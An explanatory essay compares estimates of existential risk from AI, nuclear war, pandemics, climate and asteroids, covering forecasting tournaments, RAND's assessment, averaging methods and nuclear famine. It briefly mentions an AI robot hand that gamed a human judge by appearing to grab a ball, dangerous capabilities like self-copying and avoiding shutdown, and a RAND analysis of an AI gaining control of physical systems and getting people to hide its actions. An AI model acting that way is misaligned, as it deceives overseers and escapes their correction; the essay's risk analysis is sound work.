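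Even the experts put nuclear war well ahead of AI for the period to 2030. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by then, but less than twice as likely by 2100. They also thought it more likely than AI to cause extinction by 2030 (0.001% against 0.0001%), but put AI ahead from 2050. Nuclear weapons already exist, whereas most of the AI systems that worry people did not in 2022. People could accept all these numbers and still name different top risks, depending on whether they care about the next few years or the whole century.

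The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although superforecasters thought nuclear catastrophe more likely. After the tournament, superforecasters ranked nuclear war first and AI second when asked how to split $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on any of these risks. Hadshar suggests they saw AI as underfunded at the margin. By 2022, research and diplomacy on nuclear risk were long established, so one more researcher might well have made less difference there.

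### Why debate did not close the gap

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither experts nor superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views, although the organisers had hoped the two groups would learn from each other. The domain experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

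The format may be partly to blame. In an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most, said the debate was spread thinly over 59 questions. He did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many of the superforecasters he met suspected that recent AI progress was the kind of hype that had disappointed people before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates, who mostly used anonymous usernames.

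In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. In this design, called an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

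The sceptics' forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Argument explains only part of that drop, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of it either. The participants searched for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the participants expected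 the answer to narrow the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Both groups expected very powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Much of their disagreement about this century was about how soon AI would transform the world. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a population crash or widespread misery within the next thousand years.

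The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from human history, in which the arrival of people on most continents drove many large mammals extinct. Events before 2030 are unlikely to show which starting point is better for predicting 2100. The sceptics still took the risk seriously despite their low estimates. One called 1% a high risk, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die.

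### What the forecasters got wrong by 2025

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compares those answers with the predictions. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

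| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. One general improvement in language models could produce all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

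The rest of the results give little support for the idea that the experts' higher estimates of AI risk are also more accurate. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. They predicted that direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, would collect 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

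Individual accuracy didn't predict views about 2100 either. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and found no significant link with their estimates of long-term risk from any source. The typical participant also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. That rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions reward people for expecting little change, which is useful in most years, but the resulting scores are almost no help in identifying who would foresee an unprecedented disaster.

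After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to estimate the risk of human extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100 without this assumption. The experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. This suggests that superforecasters might have raised their estimate fourfold or more had they expected faster progress, but the experts' estimate would still have been several times higher. Faster AI progress than expected is therefore a good reason to distrust the lowest forecasts of 2022, but it doesn't justify adopting any particular higher one.

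### Ord's estimates and the choice of experts

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) has probably done more than any other book to popularise numerical rankings of existential risk. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at 1 in 6. He estimated the risk at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours), 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from all natural hazards combined.

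Ord and the superforecasters disagree about how AI compares with nuclear war. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' figure for AI is five times theirs for nuclear war. They also disagree about engineered pathogens. Ord thought pathogens about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as pathogens to cause extinction. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risk, though not on the size of the risks, but this is roughly true only of nuclear war and natural risks.

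Definitions may account for some of this, since Ord's estimates cover more than extinction. If advanced AI is unusually capable of locking in a bad future that people survive, his wider definition should raise his estimate for AI more than his estimate for nuclear war. Definitions cannot explain everything, though, because Hadshar also lists an estimate by Fodor that, like Ord's, covers existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. Fodor puts the probability at 0.0005%, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's estimate.

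When disagreement is this large, it matters a great deal who counts as an expert. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Many effective altruists already considered AI a leading threat to humanity. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another reader suggests that the experts who chose to spend months debating existential risks, and then stayed, were unusually open to strange ideas.

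This would probably raise the experts' estimates, but it may have less effect on how they rank the hazards. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to do so for pathogens and nuclear weapons, and a general tendency to expect disaster would raise the estimates for every hazard. If the experts had copied Ord's views, the nuclear specialists would have put the chance of extinction at 0.1% or less, not 0.55%.

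LEAP allows a rough comparison with the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament, whom the institute recruited in a different way. Those specialists gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The median LEAP expert gave 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Even the higher LEAP estimate was below the tournament's, although AI had meanwhile advanced much faster than the tournament's participants expected. The difference may be due more to who was recruited than to what happened between the two surveys.

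Forecasters' estimates also depend on which group is asked. In summer 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 30% chance of a global catastrophe, while superforecasters gave 9% on a similarly worded question. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about existential risk. The participants who were best at reciprocal scoring, which tests how well people predict others' forecasts, made lower estimates than their peers. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088%. But superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. They are a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts together, so the score may partly measure how well they know each other.

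### How leaders rank the risks

A survey of people with wider interests gives yet another order. The World Economic Forum, which holds a yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, surveyed more than 1,300 people for its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). The report ranks 33 risks by their severity over two years and over ten. Respondents were also asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026.

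| Risk | Crisis in 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1st | 1st | 19th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Extreme weather events | 3rd | 4th | 1st |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 13th | 24th | 3rd |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th | 30th | 5th |

Geoeconomic confrontation covers sanctions, trade restrictions and similar uses of economic power against rivals. It tops the near-term ranking but falls out of the top ten on the ten-year list, where environmental risks take the first three places. AI rises 25 places between the two-year and ten-year lists, more than any other risk. As in the tournament, AI is more prominent over a longer horizon, but here climate and nature risks rank above it.

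AI ranks 8th for 2026 but 30th over two years, and the form of the questions may explain more of this difference than the forum's own account does. Only 4% of respondents chose AI as the likeliest crisis of 2026, but that was enough for 8th place because votes were split among 33 risks. A small group of very worried people can raise a hazard's rank in a pick-one question but barely affect a severity ranking to which everyone contributes. The forum suggests that AI ranks low over two years because respondents see its harm as distant or as part of other risks, such as war and misinformation. The idea that they see the harm as distant seems hard to reconcile with AI's top-ten place for the current year.

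The forum's list also makes concern about nuclear war hard to measure. About 1% of respondents chose "biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards" for 2026, according to figures from the World Economic Forum, while 14% chose armed conflict between states. Someone who fears a nuclear war between Russia and NATO could reasonably choose either. Infectious diseases ranked 27th in the two-year ranking, though both YouGov's respondents and the tournament's superforecasters placed pandemics among the leading catastrophic threats. The forum asks about crises, and a trade war is far likelier than a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, so these rankings don't show that leaders have examined the chance of human extinction and dismissed it.

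### How stable are very small probabilities?

One weakness of the tournament's extinction forecasts is that few people have any practice in telling 0.4% from 0.07%, which more careful recruitment would not fix. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. A million-fold reduction would turn the public's 2% for nuclear extinction by 2100 into 1 in 50 million.

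In the discussion under the institute's announcement, a reader cited this result and asked whether experts' estimates of AI risk might also be an artefact of asking for percentages. Percentages may draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, while odds may remind them of lotteries. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament because most experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader accepted this but noted that even a thousand-fold effect would greatly change the estimates.

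The ranking may be more reliable than the estimates themselves. If asking for odds lowered every estimate by the same factor, AI would still rank above nuclear war as an extinction risk. But superforecasters' estimate for AI is only five times their estimate for nuclear war, so a moderate difference in how the format affects the two estimates could reverse their order.

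## Can such different risks be measured on one scale?

Asteroid and AI risks can both be written as percentages, but the estimates rest on different kinds of evidence. Astronomers count objects in the sky, while forecasters weigh arguments about machines that nobody has built yet. When a team at RAND, an American research organisation, assessed six catastrophic hazards for the US government in 2024, it decided that comparing them mainly by probability would hide more than it revealed. Others argue that governments have to choose between risks anyway, and that stating a rough estimate is better than relying on an unstated one.

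### Where the probabilities come from

Asteroid risk has the best evidence. Geologists have found traces of past impacts, and astronomers can track the objects now near Earth and calculate their orbits. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an object large enough to devastate a city hits about once a century, one that could devastate a country about once in 100,000 years, and one that could devastate the whole planet about once in 10 million years.

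Observation can also lower the estimated odds. By Ord's figures, an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide hits Earth in about one century in 6,000. Astronomers have tracked 95% of these asteroids and found none on course to hit us soon. That leaves a twentieth of the risk, which matches Ord's figure of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century.

Supervolcanoes also have a record, but it is less complete. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, and erosion has probably destroyed the evidence of others. Willis and colleagues put the annual chance of another at 6.7 in 100,000, or about 0.7% per century. This figure covers any eruption above a minimum size, whether or not it would cause a global catastrophe. Toba was about seven times that size, which helps explain why estimates for an eruption like Toba are much lower.

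Climate scientists estimate the probability of different amounts of warming with physical models, which they can check against measured temperatures. The number of people a given amount of warming would kill depends on harvests, migration and governments, which are much harder to model.

There is very little data for estimating the risk of nuclear war. States have used nuclear weapons in only one war, in 1945, and never against an enemy that could retaliate with its own. Analysts therefore also look at crises and false alarms. If a serious crisis occurs every 20 years and has a one-in-five chance of ending in nuclear war, the risk is 1% a year. The mathematician Martin Hellman, whose work Willis and colleagues cite, estimates about the same risk, with a range from 0.3% to 3%. Over the 77 years to 2100, an annual risk of 1% amounts to a 54% chance of nuclear war, but the ends of his range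 give 21% and 90%.

Pandemics fall in between. History says a good deal about natural outbreaks and almost nothing about deliberately engineered ones.

The case for AI risk consists of arguments supported by early warning signs. Willis and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Paul Christiano and others trained a robot hand to grab a ball, with a human observer judging its success. The system learned to place the hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grab the ball. This shows that a system can score well without achieving its goal, but we cannot estimate from this experiment how often such failures would end in catastrophe if a far more capable system were running something important.

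Researchers can estimate the risk from asteroids and volcanoes by counting past impacts and eruptions, because people have almost no influence on how often these happen. The risk of nuclear war can change within a week, and the systems in the worst AI scenarios do not exist yet. A long safe record is therefore much weaker evidence about nuclear war and AI.

### RAND's alternative to a ranking

Congress ordered the RAND assessment through the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate a study of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The law defines existential risk only as the potential for human extinction (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*), so a permanent world dictatorship would not qualify.

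Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not focusing on probabilities. For several hazards, the evidence is so thin that they would have low confidence in any probability, even one from a careful survey of experts. They also think that multiplying probability by harm discards what planners most need to know, which is how each catastrophe would unfold and where someone could interrupt it.

Instead, they ask the same questions about every hazard and describe its consequences in four categories. Mortality is the rough number of deaths, from "millions or fewer" up to billions. Ecosystem instability covers damage to the natural systems that people depend on. Societal instability covers failures of economies and governments. Reduced human capability, which they admit is the hardest to define, covers losses such as poorer health or people having less control over their lives. A disaster that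 killed relatively few people but stopped governments from functioning could count as a catastrophe.

The table summarises their findings on likelihood, evidence and trends.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Geological record and observations of the sky | Constant or falling |
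| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that they occur, weak on when, where and global effects | Constant |
| Climate change | Warming above 4°C: less than 1% | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades and tipping points | Rising |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Rising |
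| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Rising, or too uncertain to say |

Supereruptions and asteroid or comet impacts are the only two hazards with usable long-run frequencies, and neither is getting worse. The risks that seem to be rising all depend on human decisions, so the past is a poor guide to them. Willis and colleagues consider the evidence good enough to call supereruptions and catastrophic impacts very unlikely, but they think the chance of global catastrophe or extinction from the other four hazards cannot be reliably estimated.

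The last entry for AI reflects an inconsistency in the report. Its table of trends lists AI risk as increasing, but the text says the uncertainties are too large to determine any change with confidence. Both could be defensible if the direction of the change is clearer than its size, but an official could quote the report to support either view.

Willis and colleagues also write that no compelling evidence shows that an AI takeover could occur within 30 years, and that its likelihood over a century is unknowable. Elsewhere in the report, they warn that low confidence is not the same as low probability, so these statements do not amount to a finding that a takeover is improbable.

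Their method makes the hazards easier to compare one feature at a time, but a government with one budget still has to decide how much a well-understood small risk matters next to a poorly understood one that might be large. The report recommends detailed plans where the evidence is adequate and research where it isn't, though it doesn't say how to divide the money.

### Why the pessimistic model sets the average

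Suppose that an official consults two models of AI risk and finds them equally credible. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10, the other at 1 in 10,000. The mean is about 5%:

(0.1 + 0.0001) ÷ 2 = 0.05005

The higher estimate dominates, as it did in the earlier calculation of expected deaths. Even if the official were 90% sure the optimists were right, the result would be about 1%, a hundred times the optimists' figure.

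The geometric mean, which multiplies the two probabilities and takes the square root, is about 0.3%, roughly a sixteenth of the simple mean. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that simple means mislead when the uncertainty in a chain of probabilities spans several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and the paper puts the true risk as more likely than not below 3%. In the forum discussion of the paper, one commenter defends a version of the geometric mean as the default for combining such estimates but accepts that there is also a reasonable argument for simple means.

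The choice should depend on what the two numbers represent. If they are two noisy guesses at the same quantity, as when two people estimate the weight of an ox, a geometric mean may be sensible because it keeps one wild guess from dominating. If the official really thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is 1 in 10, half of that danger belongs in any calculation of expected deaths, and the simple mean is correct. Bates still has a point about presentation. The risk in the example is either 10% or 0.01%, and "5%" doesn't tell people what either model implies. Research that showed which model was right could be far more useful than more averaging.

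### Mistaken models and heavy tails

Very small probabilities have a related problem. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discuss the safety arguments for particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. When scientists calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, they might have made a mistake. The full probability has two parts:

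P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a disaster would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument were flawed, the part of the formula that covers flawed arguments comes to 1 in a million. That is a thousand times the published figure, which mostly reflects how safe the accelerator is if the scientists are right.

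Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in a million, or who dismisses extinction from nuclear war, should therefore ask how sure they are of their reasoning. Allowing for error has much less effect on high estimates. If a forecaster says 10% and there is a one-in-ten chance that the whole argument is worthless, the estimate falls only to 9%, even if the risk would be zero in that case.

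The harm a hazard would cause can be as uncertain as its probability. A hazard has a heavy tail when its extreme outcomes are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In the table's two invented examples, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an outcome a hundred times less likely for the thin-tailed hazard, but only five times less likely for the heavy-tailed one.

| Deaths | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: expected deaths | Heavy tail: probability | Heavy tail: expected deaths |
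|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 100 million | 0.0001% | 100 | 0.04% | 40,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.000001% | 10 | 0.008% | 80,000 |

Preparing for the most likely disaster covers most of the expected deaths from the thin-tailed hazard. But more than half of the expected deaths from the heavy-tailed hazard come from the worst case in the table, which a planner will probably never see.

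The economist Martin Weitzman applied this idea to climate change in 2009. Scientists estimate from limited data how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so they cannot rule out extreme warming, and its probability may fall only slowly at higher temperatures. Weitzman also assumed that people would pay almost anything to avoid losing nearly everything they consume. Under these assumptions the expected loss has no upper limit, and the result of a cost-benefit analysis depends on the cut-off the analyst chooses. Expected deaths do have a limit, because only about 8 billion people are alive, unless we also count an endless series of future generations.

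Analysts can sometimes estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe from smaller events of the same kind. For example, they can count thousands of terrorist attacks and work out how quickly attacks become rarer as the death toll rises. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, argues that this would not work for AI, which has caused too few deaths to provide a good trend. Any trend would also probably give a very low risk, because it would describe today's technology instead of the future systems that worry people.

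An obvious weakness of this reasoning is that it can make almost any speculative danger look important. An alien invasion with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone has 8,000 expected deaths, and few people could prove that the chance is lower. Weitzman acknowledged that his argument might apply to asteroids, pandemics and runaway computer systems as well as the climate. Precautions can also have speculative harms, since slowing AI down might prevent a catastrophe but might also delay a vaccine that would have stopped one.

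We can reasonably require more than a possibility before we include a hazard in the calculation. Companies are trying to build highly capable AI, and researchers have documented systems that pursue the wrong goal. We have no similar evidence for an alien invasion. This is a good reason to take AI more seriously than aliens, but it isn't enough to determine whether the risk from AI is 10% or 0.01%.

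### Are AI probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability and argue that none works for human extinction by AI. An insurer can look at how often similar drivers have crashed, but there is no set of similar cases for human extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. The third way is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no good reason for a government to act on one person's judgement instead of another's.

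A good track record does not solve this, because forecasters build their records on other kinds of questions. Suppose one forecaster gives a rare event a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million. If the event does not happen, a standard scoring rule that squares the error penalises the first forecaster by 0.0001 and the second by practically zero. They would need to answer a great many such questions before anyone could tell from their scores who was better at judging rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour policies that would do more good than harm even if the existential risk were negligible.

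Defenders of forecasting reply that a government cannot avoid making a judgement, because doing nothing treats the risk as small or impossible to reduce. They add that anyone who thinks a 10% estimate has no basis should be equally suspicious of the claim that the risk is negligible, and of any confident claim that restrictions on AI would do more harm than good.

Another reply is that many decisions don't need an exact number. A researcher commenting on an essay by Marcus suggests starting with decision thresholds, the levels of risk at which someone would change their choice. Suppose that a safety rule would remove one-thousandth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion of us, and that it would cost as much as saving 1,000 lives in other ways. The rule is worth adopting if the risk is above 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%. Sceptics who put the risk at 0.12% and worriers who put it at 20% should both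 support it. If the rule cost as much as saving a million lives, the threshold would be 12.5%, and the two groups would disagree. But the assumption that the rule removes one-thousandth of the risk is no easier to justify than the probability itself.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic AI risk and that expert guesses may be the best available. (P(doom) is a nickname for an estimate of the chance of an AI apocalypse.) But Lohn argues that policymakers can ask experts for more than probabilities, and recommends additional tools for handling uncertainty. A simple alternative to a single number is a range. An expert who says "somewhere between 0.01% and 10%" tells an official much more about the state of the evidence than one who says "5%".

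Narayanan and Kapoor's objection seems right about any ranking that depends on precise AI estimates, but much of it also applies to nuclear war. Estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. Governments have never had a reliable figure, yet few people conclude that they should ignore the risk. But everyone knows that nuclear weapons exist and what they do to a city. The disagreement about AI is therefore partly about how much proof we should demand of how it would cause a catastrophe, when nobody can supply a reliable probability.

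### When one hazard works through another

Assigning each hazard its own probability also treats the hazards as separate, whereas Willis and colleagues describe AI mainly as an amplifier of other risks. It might give a leader a false report of a nuclear attack, or too much confidence that a first strike could destroy all the enemy's missiles. It might make dangerous biological knowledge easier to obtain, although people would still need the physical means to use it. AI could also reduce risks, for instance by speeding up vaccine development or improving the search for asteroids.

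These links may be weak. In late 2025, RAND summarised research that examined how AI could cause a major war and concluded that the scenarios were unlikely to trigger one directly. The researchers expected that nuclear deterrence, human oversight and leaders' usual preference for managing crises would hold.

Overlap between risks makes totals hard to interpret. Suppose that nuclear war has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and AI has a 2% chance, and that half of AI's share consists of nuclear wars that AI helped to start. Adding the two gives 6%, but the true total is 5%, because the sum counts the overlapping 1% twice. Similar double counting may have affected the experts' estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament. The AI specialists' 12% and the nuclear specialists' 8% add up to the experts' entire 20% for all causes, which leaves nothing for pandemics. But the figures are medians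 from different groups, so they wouldn't necessarily add up anyway.

Dividing the blame does not fully solve the problem. If a war needs both nuclear missiles and a faulty AI warning system, removing either one would prevent it. Abolishing the missiles would therefore remove the whole 1%, and so would fixing the AI, but adding the two benefits together would count the same 1% twice.

Another RAND team asked whether AI could use existing threats to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team of three started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

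They did not think AI could cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it controlled the entire world stockpile. They considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but the AI would have to find a way to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Speeding up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles, but deliberately releasing much more powerful greenhouse gases could in principle make the planet uninhabitable.

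The team also concluded that, to succeed, an AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps by accident, but that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

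This is useful because people can look for those four abilities without agreeing on a probability. But it does not set an upper limit on the risk. The team studied three familiar threats, so the analysis does not cover an AI that invented a new technology. Some participants in the 2022 tournament also argued that an AI could kill everyone as a side effect, without aiming at extinction. And the study defines extinction strictly. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would not count because more than 800,000 people would survive, though it would be about as bad a global catastrophe as one can imagine.

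Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more AI safety research. Most of these would reduce risk whether or not AI was involved. Baum and Barrett use similar reasoning in proposing an integrated assessment. They want researchers to study all the global catastrophic risks together, along with the actions that could reduce them, instead of producing one estimate for each hazard. This assessment could count the benefits of pandemic surveillance against both natural and engineered outbreaks. It could also count the harm if a measure against one hazard made another worse, as might happen if nuclear power reduced emissions but helped more countries build bombs.

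An integrated assessment avoids double counting in theory, but it requires estimating how every important pair of hazards interacts. Willis and colleagues have low confidence in current knowledge of these indirect effects. For now, the approach is probably most useful for finding actions that appear effective against several hazards at once, since these are worth taking even if nobody knows exactly how much each risk contributes.

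### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is the best-known attempt to put many risks on one scale, but it has no unit of measurement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded in 1945 by Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists, introduced the clock in 1947. Midnight stands for global catastrophe. Each year the Bulletin's Science and Security Board decides where to set the hands, in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

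The board moves the Doomsday Clock's hands forward or back according to whether the world has taken steps against the main threats, not by feeding probabilities into a formula. On 27 January 2026 it moved them four seconds forward, to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest they have ever been. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, AI and disinformation among the threats that the board thought had worsened. On AI, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) mentions the use of language models in critical processes and continuing doubts about their accuracy. These concerns affect the same clock setting as the nuclear and climate threats, though they are much more immediate than the loss of control that dominates forecasts of extinction.

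The Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026) notes that the clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight at the end of the Cold War. The board has since switched from counting minutes to counting seconds. A second on the clock doesn't correspond to any amount of risk, so the danger isn't necessarily twelve times greater now that the remaining time is a twelfth of what it was then. The clock also doesn't always reflect sudden changes. It stayed at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the Bulletin moved it back to 12 minutes the following year.

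The Doomsday Clock shows each year whether a group of experts thinks the world is becoming safer. It is easy to understand and hard to ignore, but much less helpful for choosing between hazards, because it combines them all into one reading. Progress on climate could cancel out a worsening nuclear threat and leave the hands where they were, and the clock cannot show how much of its four-second move in 2026 was due to AI.

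## How does AI risk compare with the risk of nuclear war?

A large nuclear war could starve billions of people, and governments already own the weapons to fight one. The worst AI disasters depend on systems that nobody has built yet, but they might leave fewer survivors and less time to react. It is also hard to govern both hazards with the same methods, because inspectors can count missiles, but counting computer chips reveals little about how people use them.

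### From burning cities to famine

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which a committee of scientists wrote at Congress's request, describes how a nuclear war could damage harvests on the other side of the world. The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more in the rubble. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards.

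The damage then depends largely on how high the soot rises. Rain and settling remove it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years and block sunlight. The land below cools, rainfall patterns change and crops fail, even in countries that took no part in the war.

Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the resulting famine in 2022. They ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, and used the results in models of fisheries and of four major crops. They then assumed that countries would stop trading food, and worked out how many people each country could feed. These are four of their six scenarios:

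| War | Weapons used | Soot, million tonnes | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, about 15 times as many people go without food as die in the attacks. But some of the scenarios are extreme. India and Pakistan together have fewer than 500 warheads. The National Academies committee proposes that future studies use 2,000 warheads for a war between major powers and 150 for a regional one. It thinks countries would be more likely to fire about half of their weapons than all of them.

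Halving the number of warheads might not halve the famine after a nuclear war, because once smoke blocks most sunlight, more smoke makes little difference. The first thousand warheads could therefore harm crops more than the second thousand. Farmers might also have only one season to adapt, whereas they can respond to global warming over decades.

### Would the soot rise high enough?

Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether burning cities would put it there. Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, generally don't.

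Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests matter here. If a successful first strike would also starve the attacker, threatening one makes much less sense, and so does some of the spending on weapons for it. Ross concedes that the civilian scientists were not politically neutral either. These interests are a reason to check both sides' results carefully, but they aren't evidence of how high soot rises.

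Much of the technical dispute is about how much there is to burn. In 1945 a firestorm destroyed much of Hiroshima, but none formed in Nagasaki, where hills broke up the city. In 2018 a Los Alamos team led by Jon Reisner simulated fires from a limited war between India and Pakistan and concluded that the war was highly unlikely to cause significant global cooling. Alan Robock and other civilian researchers replied that the team had modelled an area with too little fuel for a firestorm. The 1945 fires can't settle the question because modern cities contain different materials and it is unclear whether firefighters could work after an attack.

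The National Academies committee did not side with either camp. It did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout and gave no death toll for any scenario. It considers the science weakest on the fires and on how ecosystems and societies would respond, with uncertainty growing at each step from one to the other. It wants several teams to run their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists already do.

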